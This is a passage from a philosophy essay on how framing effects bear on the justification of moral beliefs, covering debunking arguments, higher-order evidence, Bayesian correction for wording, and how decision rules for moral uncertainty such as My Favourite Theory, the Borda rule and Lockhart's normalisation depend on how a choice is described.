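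Kumar and May give a more general reason for thinking that most moral beliefs are safe. They argue that we can debunk a belief (show that it is unjustified, not that it is false) only if it rests *mainly* on a defective process. Letting the wording decide a moral question is certainly defective, but they deny that wording is a main basis of moral belief. In most of the studies that Sinnott-Armstrong cites, the average answer stayed on the same side of the midpoint, and in the others it barely crossed. Intentions and outcomes affect moral judgements far more than wording does. For example, people condemn someone who deliberately poisons a colleague, and Kumar and May know of no experiment in which wording or order reversed such a judgement. They conclude that frames reverse only people's unconfident verdicts on tricky dilemmas.

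The conclusion is plausible, but averages are weak support for it. The Trapdoor ratings stayed below the midpoint even though at least 28% of participants would have changed their verdict in the other order. Requiring a defective process to be the *main* basis of a belief also seems too strict. If the reasons for and against pulling the lever are almost evenly balanced, a person may base her view almost entirely on the deaths, and the small influence of the word "kill" may still decide her verdict. Our belief about the poisoner is protected because the reasons against poisoning are much stronger than anything wording could add.

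May also defended this position in his book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), arguing that framing effects are small and affect only a minority of moral judgements. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) replied in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that he had underestimated the effects, and that they would be a problem even if his estimates were correct. If people can't tell which of their beliefs are affected, for example, it would be sensible to check each one before relying on it. In *Defending optimistic rationalism*, his response to commentators the same year, May described his optimism as only "glass half full".

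Unlike the cartons, beliefs can show outward signs of trouble. A person can often tell whether she is facing a dilemma, whether she feels torn, and whether people she respects disagree. These signs aren't perfect, since the philosophers who claimed a stable opinion on the disease problem still chose differently depending on the wording. But they give her more reason to check her verdict on Switch than her verdict on the poisoner. Kumar and May likewise recommend selective debunking, which uses experiments to find where people treat like cases differently. For example, if researchers showed that a defendant's race affected judgements of blame, they would have reason to distrust those judgements but not moral beliefs as a whole.

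### How much reliability is enough

Demaree-Cotton's figure of 80% doesn't settle whether a belief that is only 80% reliable can be justified. She is inclined to think it can, at least in the sense of having initial justification that further evidence could remove. She is less sure about figures between 70% and 80%. She holds that Sinnott-Armstrong must explain why the experiments show moral beliefs to be too unreliable to be justified, since his example of 45% error concerns a much less reliable belief. That seems fair, because premise 2 is his, but an intuition that 80% is good enough won't persuade anyone with the opposite intuition.

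Whether framing effects undermine the justification of a moral belief may depend on how the belief is used. If a philosopher rests a theory on five intuitions, and each independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% each, it is about 77%. A level of reliability that is acceptable for a single opinion about a trolley case can therefore be much too low for a theory that has to explain several cases.

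McDonald and colleagues argue that how much unreliability is acceptable also depends on the stakes. An error in a hypothetical case may do no harm, but moral mistakes in real life can break up families and turn friends against each other. Demaree-Cotton takes seriously the idea that more important beliefs need to meet a higher standard, but points out that Sinnott-Armstrong has not defended a particular standard for moral beliefs.

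Philosophers disagree about whether a belief needs more evidence to be justified when the stakes are higher, or whether only acting on it does. A climber has the same evidence about an old rope whether she means to hang her rucksack from it or climb on it, which suggests that her belief that it will hold is equally justified in both cases. Yet she ought to test the rope before trusting it with her life. Both sides can agree that an official choosing between programmes for 600 people should check whether another wording would change her mind, even if a student discussing the same problem in a seminar need not.

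Demaree-Cotton suggests that we might tolerate more unreliability if framing effects only made people stricter, because they would then not lead anyone to permit a seriously wrong act. The trolley experiments give this some support. But strictness can also do harm. If turning the trolley is right, someone who refuses because she has just thought about Footbridge lets five people die to spare one. The wording of the disease problem changes which programme people favour, rather than making them stricter or more lenient, and either choice may be wrong.

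### Removing a doubt and inferring a belief

If someone checks her verdict under several frames and it stays the same, Sinnott-Armstrong can argue that she has abandoned intuitionism. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* presents his reasoning as a dilemma. If a person has no reason to think that some of her moral beliefs are reliably formed, the evidence of bias and disagreement leaves those beliefs unjustified. If she does have a reason, they are no longer justified *non-inferentially*, because she has another belief to support them.

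Demaree-Cotton replies that removing a reason for doubt is different from inferring the belief. She considers three beliefs that a person might hold:

- It is wrong to turn the trolley.
- Framing effects are not strong enough to undermine the justification of moral intuitions.
- My intuition that it is wrong to turn the trolley is justified.

The belief about framing effects helps support the belief that the intuition is justified. But it does not support the belief that turning the trolley is wrong, because the strength of framing effects implies nothing about trolleys. If the person was justified in thinking it wrong to turn the trolley, her justification still comes from the intuition.

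For example, a visitor to a gallery might believe that a wall is red because it looks red. When a guard tells her that some rooms have red lighting, she looks up and sees that the lamps are white. She can't infer from this that the wall is red, because white lamps could also be shining on a blue wall. She still believes it is red because of how it looks, and seeing the white lamps only removes a reason to distrust its appearance.

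Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that once the guard has spoken, the visitor is justified only if she has a reason to think the lamps are white, so her belief now depends on that reason. This is true in a sense, but on his own definition, a belief is inferentially justified only if its justification depends on the believer's being able to infer *that belief* from another, and she can't infer the colour of the wall from the colour of the lamps. He could widen the definition to cover beliefs whose justification depends on another belief that removes a doubt. But then most beliefs based on sight would count as inferentially justified once we know about illusions, and intuitionists could accept that moral beliefs are in the same position.

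A person could infer that turning the trolley is probably wrong, since she has the intuition that it is wrong and her intuitions about such cases are usually true. She would then need evidence that her intuitions are usually true, and framing experiments provide evidence only about whether they are stable. So if her verdict on Switch stays the same in both wordings, and both before and after she considers Footbridge, she has answered the doubt that framing raised but has no new argument for the verdict. If her verdict changes and nothing she can find in the case explains the change, the intuition alone no longer gives her justification for either verdict.

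## Moral credences that move with the frame

An agent who works with credences can treat a moral intuition as evidence rather than simply trusting or rejecting it. She can ask how likely she was to have the intuition if it were false. Sinnott-Armstrong doubts whether framed intuitions justify beliefs; she can instead ask how far each intuition should move her credence.

### Weighing a verdict by its frame

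Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that an act is wrong, and she knows how the wording of a case affects her judgement.

| Wording of the case | Chance that she judges the act wrong if it is wrong | Chance that she judges it wrong if it is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill" | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "Save" | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The word "kill" makes her more likely to judge the act wrong, whether or not it is. Suppose she hears the case described as killing and judges the act wrong. The prior probability that the act is wrong and she judges it wrong is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The prior probability that it is permissible and she still judges it wrong is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating credences on evidence, her new credence that the act is wrong should be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.62. If she made the same judgement under "save", her credence should be about 0.71,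 because she is less likely to judge any act wrong under that wording.

If she judges the act wrong under both wordings, the two probabilities are 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, and her credence should be 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. If she judges it wrong under "kill" and permissible under "save", both probabilities are 0.2, so her credence should return to 0.5.

Now suppose acting has a choiceworthiness of 4 if the act is permissible and −2 if it is wrong, while refraining has a choiceworthiness of 0. Acting then maximises her expected choiceworthiness unless her credence that the act is wrong is above 2/3.

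| Her verdict | Credence that the act is wrong | Expected choiceworthiness of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, having heard only "kill" | 0.62 | +0.3 |
| Wrong, having heard only "save" | 0.71 | −0.3 |
| Wrong under both | 0.80 | −0.8 |
| Wrong under one, permissible under the other | 0.50 | +1.0 |

An agent who ignores the frame and treats any verdict as 80% reliable will have a credence of 0.8 that the act is wrong once she judges it wrong under "kill". She will refrain, because she values acting at −0.8. An agent who corrects for the frame values acting at about +0.3, so she will act even though she has just judged the act wrong. Her verdict was weak evidence, and by these figures she would lose more by refraining from a permissible act than by doing a wrong one.

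The uncorrected agent overestimates her reliability, since with these figures her verdicts are right only 65% of the time under either wording. But she needs to know which way each wording pushes her as well as how often she is right. If she applied the 65% figure regardless of the frame, the verdict "wrong" would always give her a credence of 0.65, and she would act even when the verdict came from "save", where she ought to refrain.

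Correcting for the frame also prevents a speaker from predictably shifting her credence by choosing the wording. Before she hears the case, she has a 65% chance of judging the act wrong under "kill" and a 35% chance under "save". If she treats each verdict as 80% reliable, her credence that the act is wrong will average 0.59 under "kill" and 0.41 under "save". If she corrects for the frame, it will average 0.5 under both. The wording can still affect what she does. Under "kill", neither verdict would take her corrected credence above 2/3, so she will act whatever she judges. Surprisingly, then, a speaker who wants her to act would do better to say "kill". She can prevent this by considering the other wording too.

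All this assumes that the two verdicts are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether the act is wrong, her verdict under one wording doesn't help predict her verdict under the other. This may well be false. A rule she learned as a child could make her condemn the act under both wordings, or she may remember her first answer and want to look consistent. If she simply repeats her first answer, the second verdict adds no evidence, and someone who began with "kill" should stay at 0.62. A less extreme possibility is that she condemns an act under "save" only when she would also condemn it under "kill". Two verdicts of "wrong" are then only as strong as evidence as the one under "save", which gives 0.71 instead of 0.8. Opposite verdicts still give 0.5.

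The figures are also hard to estimate, because experiments do not reveal how often people's verdicts are right. Suppose half of a large set of acts were wrong, and experimenters found that people condemned 65% of the set when the acts were described as "kill". That result fits the chances of 0.8 and 0.5 in the example, but it also fits 0.65 and 0.65, which would make the verdict uninformative, and 0.95 and 0.35, which would give the agent a credence of 0.73 that the act is wrong and make her refrain. She has to rely partly on other moral beliefs to choose between these pairs.

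### Knowing that one would have judged otherwise

People usually meet a case in one wording and can only guess how they would have judged it in another. Suppose our agent has judged the act wrong under "kill", and someone who knows her very well convinces her that she would have judged it permissible under "save". This is as much evidence as the second verdict itself would be, and should lower her credence that the act is wrong from 0.62 to 0.5.

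By contrast, learning only that she *might* have judged otherwise is no reason for her to go below 0.62. In the example, after she condemns the act under "kill", she would probably call it permissible under "save". Her credence would be 0.5 if she gave the opposite verdict and 0.8 if she gave the same one, and the average of these, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.62. The possibility should worry someone who has been treating her verdicts as 80% reliable, but someone who has already allowed for the frame would be counting it twice if they lowered their credence again.

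The agent is like someone who learns that an equally good judge disagrees with her. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes two friends who always split the restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often when they disagreed. This time one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks that each should become about equally confident in the two answers, and that neither may reason "it's $43, so my friend must have made a mistake". If the agent had heard the other wording, she would have had the same facts and abilities, so the judgement she would have made then seems to deserve as much weight as the friend's.

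The problem may just be disagreement. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school and later noticed that people trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while people trained at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) argued that such a discovery is worrying only because it indicates something else worrying, such as disagreement.

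Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that disagreement and irrelevant influences are both evidence of error, and that either can occur without the other. If a dictator has brainwashed everybody, the lack of dissent is not reassuring. Similarly, if everyone learned the trolley case from one textbook that talked only about killing, they might all agree and all be wrong. Appealing to people who merely could have disagreed is also a problem, because we can imagine someone who disagrees with any belief. The agent's other self matters because she is a good guide to how easily the agent goes wrong.

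Epistemologists call evidence of this kind higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines it as evidence that bears on a believer's rational capacities, epistemic performance or evidential situation. In Christensen's main example, a man solves an easy logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people fail at such puzzles while feeling normal. He is immune, and his answer still follows from the puzzle. Yet Christensen thinks he should lose confidence in it, setting aside reasons that are in fact conclusive because he can't trust himself to recognise them.

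Such evidence also bears only on the judgement of the person it is about. The news about the coffee is a reason for the man to doubt his answer, but not for a friend who solved the same puzzle sober. Similarly, the fact that I heard a case described in terms of killing is a reason to give my verdict less weight, but not a reason for you to give yours less weight if you heard it described in terms of saving, even if we both know who heard what.

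Ronald Dworkin rejected this line of thought, holding that someone who has good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that her upbringing led her to it. Vavova answers that if a person learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine, she plainly ought to doubt it, even though the hypnotist's visit is no evidence about Maine. This answer is convincing for a belief with no other support. It is less obvious for someone who has a good argument that turning the trolley is wrong and learns only that the word "kill" helped her to accept it. Christensen asks whether the drugged man in his example could rightly act on his conclusion without a second opinion if it concerned the dose for a critically ill patient. Most of us would say no, and a moral argument accepted under a suspect influence seems to need the same check.

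### Whether a judgement is like an instrument

The calculation about "kill" and "save" treats the agent's judgement like an instrument reading. Miriam Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, shows that this works well for judgements about the world. If I learn that my colour vision does no better than chance, my credence that a wall is red should go back to what it was before I looked.

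Treating a judgement as a reading causes trouble when the judgement is about what the evidence supports. Suppose a pilot reads her gauges, concludes that they show she has enough fuel, and then learns that a lack of oxygen had reduced her reasoning to guesswork. If her credence is to return to 0.5, as the one about the wall did, she must have started with a credence of 0.5 that readings like these indicate enough fuel. But then the readings alone gave her no reason to expect enough fuel. Anyone who follows this reasoning will notice that, so she can hardly go on to judge that the readings do support it. Schoenfield concludes that we can't treat judgements about what is rational as readings, at least if rationality also tells us how to use the readings.

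Moral judgements about fully described cases may face the same trouble. The agent knows everything that will happen on the tracks but is unsure whether those facts make turning the trolley wrong, much as the pilot is unsure what the gauges show. If an ideally rational person could work out from the facts alone that turning the trolley is wrong, a starting credence of 0.5 would already be a failure of rationality.

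Schoenfield suggests a solution for less than ideal people: distinguish what someone is disposed to say at once from what she would say after careful reflection. Someone who has not yet thought a question through can treat her own reflective opinion as she would an expert's, and stop doing so when she learns that something has impaired her reflection. The 0.5 in the example then describes a person who has heard the facts but not yet thought about them. The calculation therefore models how a fallible person should correct herself, which is enough for its purpose here.

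### Whether the doubt spreads to everything

Almost any moral belief has irrelevant causes, such as where the believer grew up. If every such cause were a reason for doubt, nobody could be confident of anything. White argues from this that people must sometimes be entitled to rely on their own reasoning without independent support for it.

Vavova tries to stop the doubt from spreading without letting people vouch for themselves. In one of her cases, you take part in an experiment, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. You then learn by email that half of the participants saw subliminal cues that made them find the data compelling. You can't dismiss this by reasoning that pet therapy works, so you must have been in the other half. The email makes it probable that you are in error. The experimenter who sent it could also have fallen under some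 hidden influence, but has no particular reason to think so.

Vavova therefore distinguishes two principles and accepts only the first. The first requires a person to revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. The second requires her to revise it unless she has good independent reason to think she is *not* mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. Only the second leads to general scepticism, because nobody can set aside everything she believes and still show that she is reliable.

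That principle fits framing effects well, because the evidence for them requires no moral premise. A person can set aside all her views on the disease problem and still understand that the wording changed which programme people chose. This gives her a reason to doubt her choice between the programmes, but not her belief that cruelty is wrong.

It is harder to find independent grounds for calling one frame *better*. Vavova imagines that Harvard's professors had been so charismatic that students there believed whatever they heard, while Oxford's were dull. Cohen could then have kept his belief, since he would have had a reason to trust Oxford that didn't depend on the disputed distinction. Someone who knows that she judges harshly when tired can likewise ignore what she would have said late at night. But there is no obvious reason of this sort to trust "kill" over "save". If a person says that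 "kill" is better because it draws attention to the victim's rights, she is relying on the moral view in dispute. Until she finds a better reason, she should trust the two wordings about equally, as in the example.

Often the evidence will be too weak to tell her how far to revise. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses such "gray cases", where learning about an irrelevant influence is troubling but does not justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person may still have a reason to address the worry. With framing, the obvious way to do so is to reword the case. In the example, an agent who has condemned the act under "kill" and acts at once has an expected choiceworthiness of about 0.3. If she first spends a minute considering the case under "save", she has a 62% chance of reaching the opposite verdict and acting, at +1, and a 38% chance of confirming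 her verdict and refraining, at 0. This doubles her expected choiceworthiness to about 0.6.

### Dividing a moral hypothesis into parts

Wording can also affect credences directly, rather than through verdicts on cases. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same thing, but people tend to think the second more probable. Naming the parts of a hypothesis raises its judged probability and lowers that of its alternative.

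In the theory, each description has a degree of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

The probabilities of two rival hypotheses add up to 1 under this formula, but those of three or more can add up to more than 1. Suppose someone is considering three moral theories and gives each a support of 4 when she thinks about it by name. When she lumps any two of them together as "the other theories", she gives them a combined support of only 6, instead of 8. She will then judge each theory in turn to have a probability of 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4, for a total of 1.2. Brenner and Koehler (1999) examine this loss of support when people group alternatives into a single remainder in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*.

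If credences in moral theories behave this way, what a person does could depend on the list of theories she starts with. Suppose consequentialism has a support of 4 and permits the act from the earlier example, while its rivals forbid it. The rivals have a support of 6 when they are described simply as "non-consequentialism", so her credence that the act is wrong is 0.6, and acting is worth 4 − 6 × 0.6 = +0.4. Someone then asks her about "Kant's ethics, a theory of rights, or any other non-consequentialist view", and these parts have supports of 4, 3 and 2. Her credence that the act is wrong rises to 9/13, or about 0.69. Acting is now worth about −0.15, so she should refrain, even though she has no new argument against the act.

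Naming the parts can sometimes justify changing a credence. If she had forgotten that theories of rights existed, the longer description reminded her of a possibility she should have considered. But she should then use the higher figure under the short description too, since both descriptions cover the same theories.

Tversky and Koehler studied judgements about events, so extending their theory to ethics is a conjecture. A direct test would ask one group for their credence in "non-consequentialism" and another for their credence in a list of its varieties that ends with "or any other". There is some reason to expect an effect at least as large as usual, because Tversky and Koehler found that the excess over 1 was greater when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. Moral theories have no frequencies, so people can't check their credences against a count, as they can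 with estimates of accidental deaths.

Scaling the credences down until they add up to 1 would make them coherent, but it wouldn't remove the influence of the list. In the case of the three theories, each would get 1/3. If the person first split one of them into two versions and each seemed as well supported as the whole had, that theory's share could rise to about half. There is no standard list of moral theories to settle how finely to divide them. She can at least name the parts of both sides in similar detail, and then check whether her credence in each broad family matches the sum of her credences in its members. If they don't match, she has found a framing effect in her own credences and has to think again about both figures. (Some rules for acting on moral uncertainty are sensitive to these divisions even when the credences are coherent.)

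### Weights that vary with the circumstances

An agent can have good reason to rely on a theory more in some circumstances than in others. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, propose adjusting each theory's weight to the situation, and separately for each action. Their proposal is meant for AI systems, and they treat a theory's initial weight mainly as the share of a population that supports it. In their example, a hospital is burning in a country under blockade, and a small firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin, which many diabetics may need if the blockade continues.

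Utilitarianism starts with a weight of 0.6 and a rule-based theory with 0.4. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian weight for saving the insulin by 0.1. This leaves 0.06 against 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. The benefit of saving the patient is easy to predict, so the weights for that option stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Szabo and Modgil also discuss novel situations, where rules work badly because nobody designed them for the case. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance.

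These are changes of fact, not of frame, so invariance allows the weights to respond to them. But Szabo and Modgil prove that when different actions get different weights, an agent can choose an action that every theory ranks below another. In another version of the case, one theory values saving the insulin at 1 and saving the patient at 0, and a second theory values them at 4 and 3. Both theories prefer the insulin. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient, the totals are 2.2 and about 2.6, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not consider it a fault. They also do not claim that agents ought to adjust their credences in these particular ways.

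For someone who is unsure which theory is true, letting moral credences move with the frame looks like a fault. If she is certain that one of the two theories is right, and both favour the insulin, she has no moral doubt that could favour the patient. Her doubt is about the forecast, and she can allow for it by lowering the value that each theory gives to the insulin. A short blockade would make the insulin less useful without making utilitarianism less likely to be true.

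Giving each action its own weights also makes the result depend on wording again. Since the robot can enter only one room, saving the patient is the same act as letting the insulin burn. When the act is described as saving the patient, its consequences seem easy to predict, and utilitarianism keeps its weight of 0.6. That weight should fall to 0.13 if the act is described as letting the insulin burn, because the consequences then depend on the blockade. Szabo and Modgil's original version values the act at 0 on the utilitarian theory and 3 on the rule-based one, so its total would be 1.2 under the first description and about 2.6 under the second.

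## Decision rules for moral uncertainty that depend on how a choice is described

Even if an agent's credences stay the same under every wording, the rule she uses for acting on them may not give her the same advice. She can count two similar theories as one or as two, list her options coarsely or finely, and take her decisions one at a time or together. Several well-known rules are sensitive to these differences in how she sets out the problem. A rule can also be sensitive to an extra option that nobody would choose, or to whether she judges single choices or whole plans. (Like the decoy in Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment, an extra option is not strictly a frame, but it is hard to see why a hopeless one should matter.)

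Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids most of these problems when the theories share a scale. The other rules are mostly attempts to do without one.

### Dividing a theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule that an agent should act on the moral theory in which she has the most credence. She never has to compare what is at stake on different theories, but the result can depend on how she counts them. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory, which forbids it, so the rule permits her to kill. She then learns that two slightly different theories are called utilitarianism, and she divides her 0.6 equally between them. The non-consequentialist theory now has the highest credence, with 0.4 against 0.3 for each version of utilitarianism,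 so the rule forbids her to kill. Yet both versions permit the killing, and she still thinks it is 60% likely to be permissible.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed counting two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. If Sophie is certain of this about her two versions of utilitarianism, her 0.6 is not split between them.

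MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who can distribute resources unequally for a larger total benefit or equally for a slightly smaller one. She has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total. The other 0.98 is in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off and favours the equal distribution. But she doesn't know exactly how much extra weight is right, so she divides the 0.98 equally among 98 versions, giving each a credence of 0.01. The versions agree about the present choice but disagree in a few rare cases she might one day face, so Gustafsson and Torpman's principle counts them as 98 theories. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and the principle requires her to choose the unequal distribution, which she thinks is 98% likely to be wrong.

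The principle also makes Tracy's choice depend on irrelevant matters. If she became certain that the rare cases would never come up, the 98 versions would merge into one theory with a credence of 0.98, and she would have to switch to the equal distribution, even though she had learned nothing new about either distribution.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, answers that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that Tracy should choose whichever option is most likely to be right, a rule called My Favourite Option. How she counts theories makes no difference to this rule, but the rule can rank options in a cycle. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, Jason is hiring one of three applicants and is unsure what should count. He has a credence of 0.3 in a view that ranks them A, B, C, 0.3 in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 0.4 in one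 that ranks them C, A, B. A is therefore 70% likely to be a better choice than B, B is 60% likely to be better than C, and C is 70% likely to be better than A. If he applies the rule to two applicants at a time, it produces an order effect even though his credences stay the same. If he compares A with B first and then the winner with C, he will hire C. If he starts with B and C, he will hire A, and if he starts with C and A, he will hire B.

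The other idea is that the 98 versions of prioritarianism belong together. Gustafsson replies that if they do, there must be a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. He also considers the weaker idea that a credence of only 0.02 is too low for a theory to determine any choice. This leads to the same circles as My Favourite Option, though less often, just as requiring a large majority makes voting paradoxes rarer but does not eliminate them. If theories with an arbitrary element, such as prioritarianism's extra weight, do badly under his rule, he thinks that may be justified.

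MacAskill and colleagues deny that their objection relies on a general ban on doing what is almost certainly wrong. Such a ban would be hard for them to accept, since they think Susan should split the drug between Anne and the chimpanzee even though she is certain that this is not the best option. Gustafsson's point about grouping is still fair, but he has to find the right grouping. He can't just group theories by similarity, because prioritarianism approaches utilitarianism as the extra weight it gives to the worse off approaches zero. A version with very little extra weight is therefore more like utilitarianism than like a version with a great deal.

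Expected choiceworthiness does not depend on the grouping. If both versions of utilitarianism give an option the value *v*, then 0.3*v* + 0.3*v* equals 0.6*v*.

### Dividing an option

Some theories rank options without implying how far apart they are. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is plausibly like this: murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. An agent cannot average such theories, so MacAskill and colleagues recommend borrowing the Borda rule from voting theory. An option's score on a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds the results and chooses the option with the highest total.

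The case of Julia, a judge, illustrates the Borda rule's appeal. She is fairly sure that a defendant is innocent and knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. She has a credence of 0.35 in a theory that ranks these options convict, retrial, acquit, 0.34 in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 0.31 in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. Under My Favourite Theory, she should convict, although conviction comes last on the other two theories. The Borda rule gives the retrial 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60, taking into account that a retrial is at least second best on every theory.

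But counting the options ranked below and above each one makes the result depend on how finely the agent divides them. Suppose Mary has promised to visit a friend and, on the way, sees a stranger whose house is flooding. She can keep her promise or stay and help. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that ranks the visit higher and 0.4 in one that ranks helping higher. The visit scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and helping scores −0.2, so by this rule she should visit. Then she notices that if she helps, she can either phone her friend to apologise or not phone. Both theories rank phoning above not phoning.

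| Option | Score on theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Score on theory 2 (credence 0.4) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Help and phone | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Help and don't phone | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |

Now she should help, although helping is no better on either theory than it was before, since she could always have phoned. "Help and phone" wins because it gains points for ranking above "help without phoning", a ruder version of the same act.

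MacAskill's remedy is to give each option a weight and have the versions of a divided option share the weight of the whole. An option's score on a theory is then the total weight of the options below it minus the total weight of those above it. This works well when the versions are equally good. Suppose Mary's credences are 0.7 and 0.3. Under the unweighted rule, the visit beats "help and phone" by 0.8 to 0.6 when she has the three options in the table. If she divides "don't phone" according to whether she leaves the phone in her pocket or her bag, "help and phone" wins by 1.6 to 1.2. If each of the three original options instead has a weight of 1/3, and the two ways of not phoning share theirs, the visit still wins, by about 0.27 to 0.20. It would win by the same scores however many equally good versions of "don't phone" she listed.

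The remedy doesn't work in the original case, where one version is better than the other. If visiting has a weight of 1/2 and the two ways of helping have 1/4 each, "help and phone" scores 0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15, while the visit scores 0.1. The visit would score higher only if helping without phoning had less than 0.2 of the total weight.

So a lot depends on where the weights come from. Christian Tarsney doubts that they can be assigned in any natural way without making the result implausibly sensitive to irrelevant facts about the situation. For example, one might weight an option by the number of ways of carrying it out. There are many more ways of not phoning than of phoning, so "don't phone" might get half the total weight and the other two options a quarter each. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, "help and phone" would then win by 0.4 to 0.3. Tarsney also objects that the Borda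 rule treats every step in a ranking as equally large, even though the reason for using it was that the theories don't specify how large the steps are.

MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have suggested that a related rule should take its weights from the agent's fundamental prior credences over possible options, which are roughly the credences she would have before seeing any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the priors she had in the past.

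Economists make the same complaint about Borda's rule in elections. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls it highly and implausibly sensitive to inferior options and to "clones", or minor variants of existing options. To fix this, he lets the weights depend on how the voters rank the alternatives. A weighting that ignored "don't phone", because both theories rank phoning higher, would return the scores in Mary's case to 0.2 and −0.2. But such weights can change when her credences change. The rule might then lose one of its main attractions, that an agent who becomes more confident in a theory never gets worse advice by that theory's standards. MacAskill and colleagues reject a family of voting methods based on head-to-head comparisons because these methods lack this property, though Tarsney prefers a method from that family.

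### Adding an option that nobody would choose

Many theories imply how far apart the options are, but not in a unit that other theories share. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025), Makins imagines a lottery winner who could give the money to a malaria charity or to close relatives. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory that values the charity at 1,000 and the family at 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a family-centred theory that values them at 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. But if all we know about the second theory is its ranking and the relative sizes of its gaps, we could equally well write its values as 4,000 and 6,000, just as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The expected choiceworthiness would then be 2,800 for the charity and 3,604 for the family.

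Normalisation is meant to remove this arbitrariness by putting the theories on a common scale. Ted Lockhart proposed the simplest method, which is to score each theory's best available option 1 and its worst 0. The agent then maximises expected choiceworthiness using these scores. But the worst option fixes one end of the scale even if nobody would choose it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of Abdullah, who awards grants and is choosing between cash transfers to poor communities (a1), leaflets promoting veganism (a2) and the eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans (a3). A fourth applicant wants to look for migraine treatments by injecting rats with huge numbers of randomly chosen chemicals (a4). Abdullah is unsure whether animals have moral status. Let his credence be 0.5 in a utilitarianism that counts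 all sentient creatures and 0.5 in one that counts only humans.

| Application | All species | Humans only | Average on Lockhart's scale, without a4 | Average on Lockhart's scale, with a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (cash) | 10 | 10 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50 | (0.857 + 1)/2 = 0.929 |
| a2 (leaflets) | 20 | 0 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50 |
| a3 (disease) | 15 | 9 | (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70 | (0.929 + 0.9)/2 = 0.914 |
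| a4 (rats) | −50 | 0 | – | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |

Without the rat experiments (a4), Abdullah should fund the disease programme. If the rat experimenter applies, he should switch to cash transfers, although both theories rank the rat experiments below both of these programmes. The new option widens the range on the all-species theory from 10 points to 70, so the disease programme's 5-point lead over cash falls from 0.5 to about 0.07 on the common scale. That is less than the 0.1 by which cash is better on the other theory.

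MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the *variance*, which measures how spread out a theory's values are across all the options and not just between the two extremes. They argue that this gives theories more equal influence. Suppose we equalise ranges over all possible decisions, and Sophie has a credence of 0.01 in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into right and wrong with nothing in between. Lying to a murderer at the door then counts as being as bad as the worst thing possible under a bounded form of utilitarianism, such as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Even a credence far below Sophie's 1% would be enough to forbid the lie. Equalising the variance reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because its values are all at the extremes. But if we apply it only to the available options, Abdullah's ranking still depends on how many applications there are. The disease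 programme beats cash by 0.30 to −0.20 when there are three, and loses by 0.73 to 0.75 when there are four.

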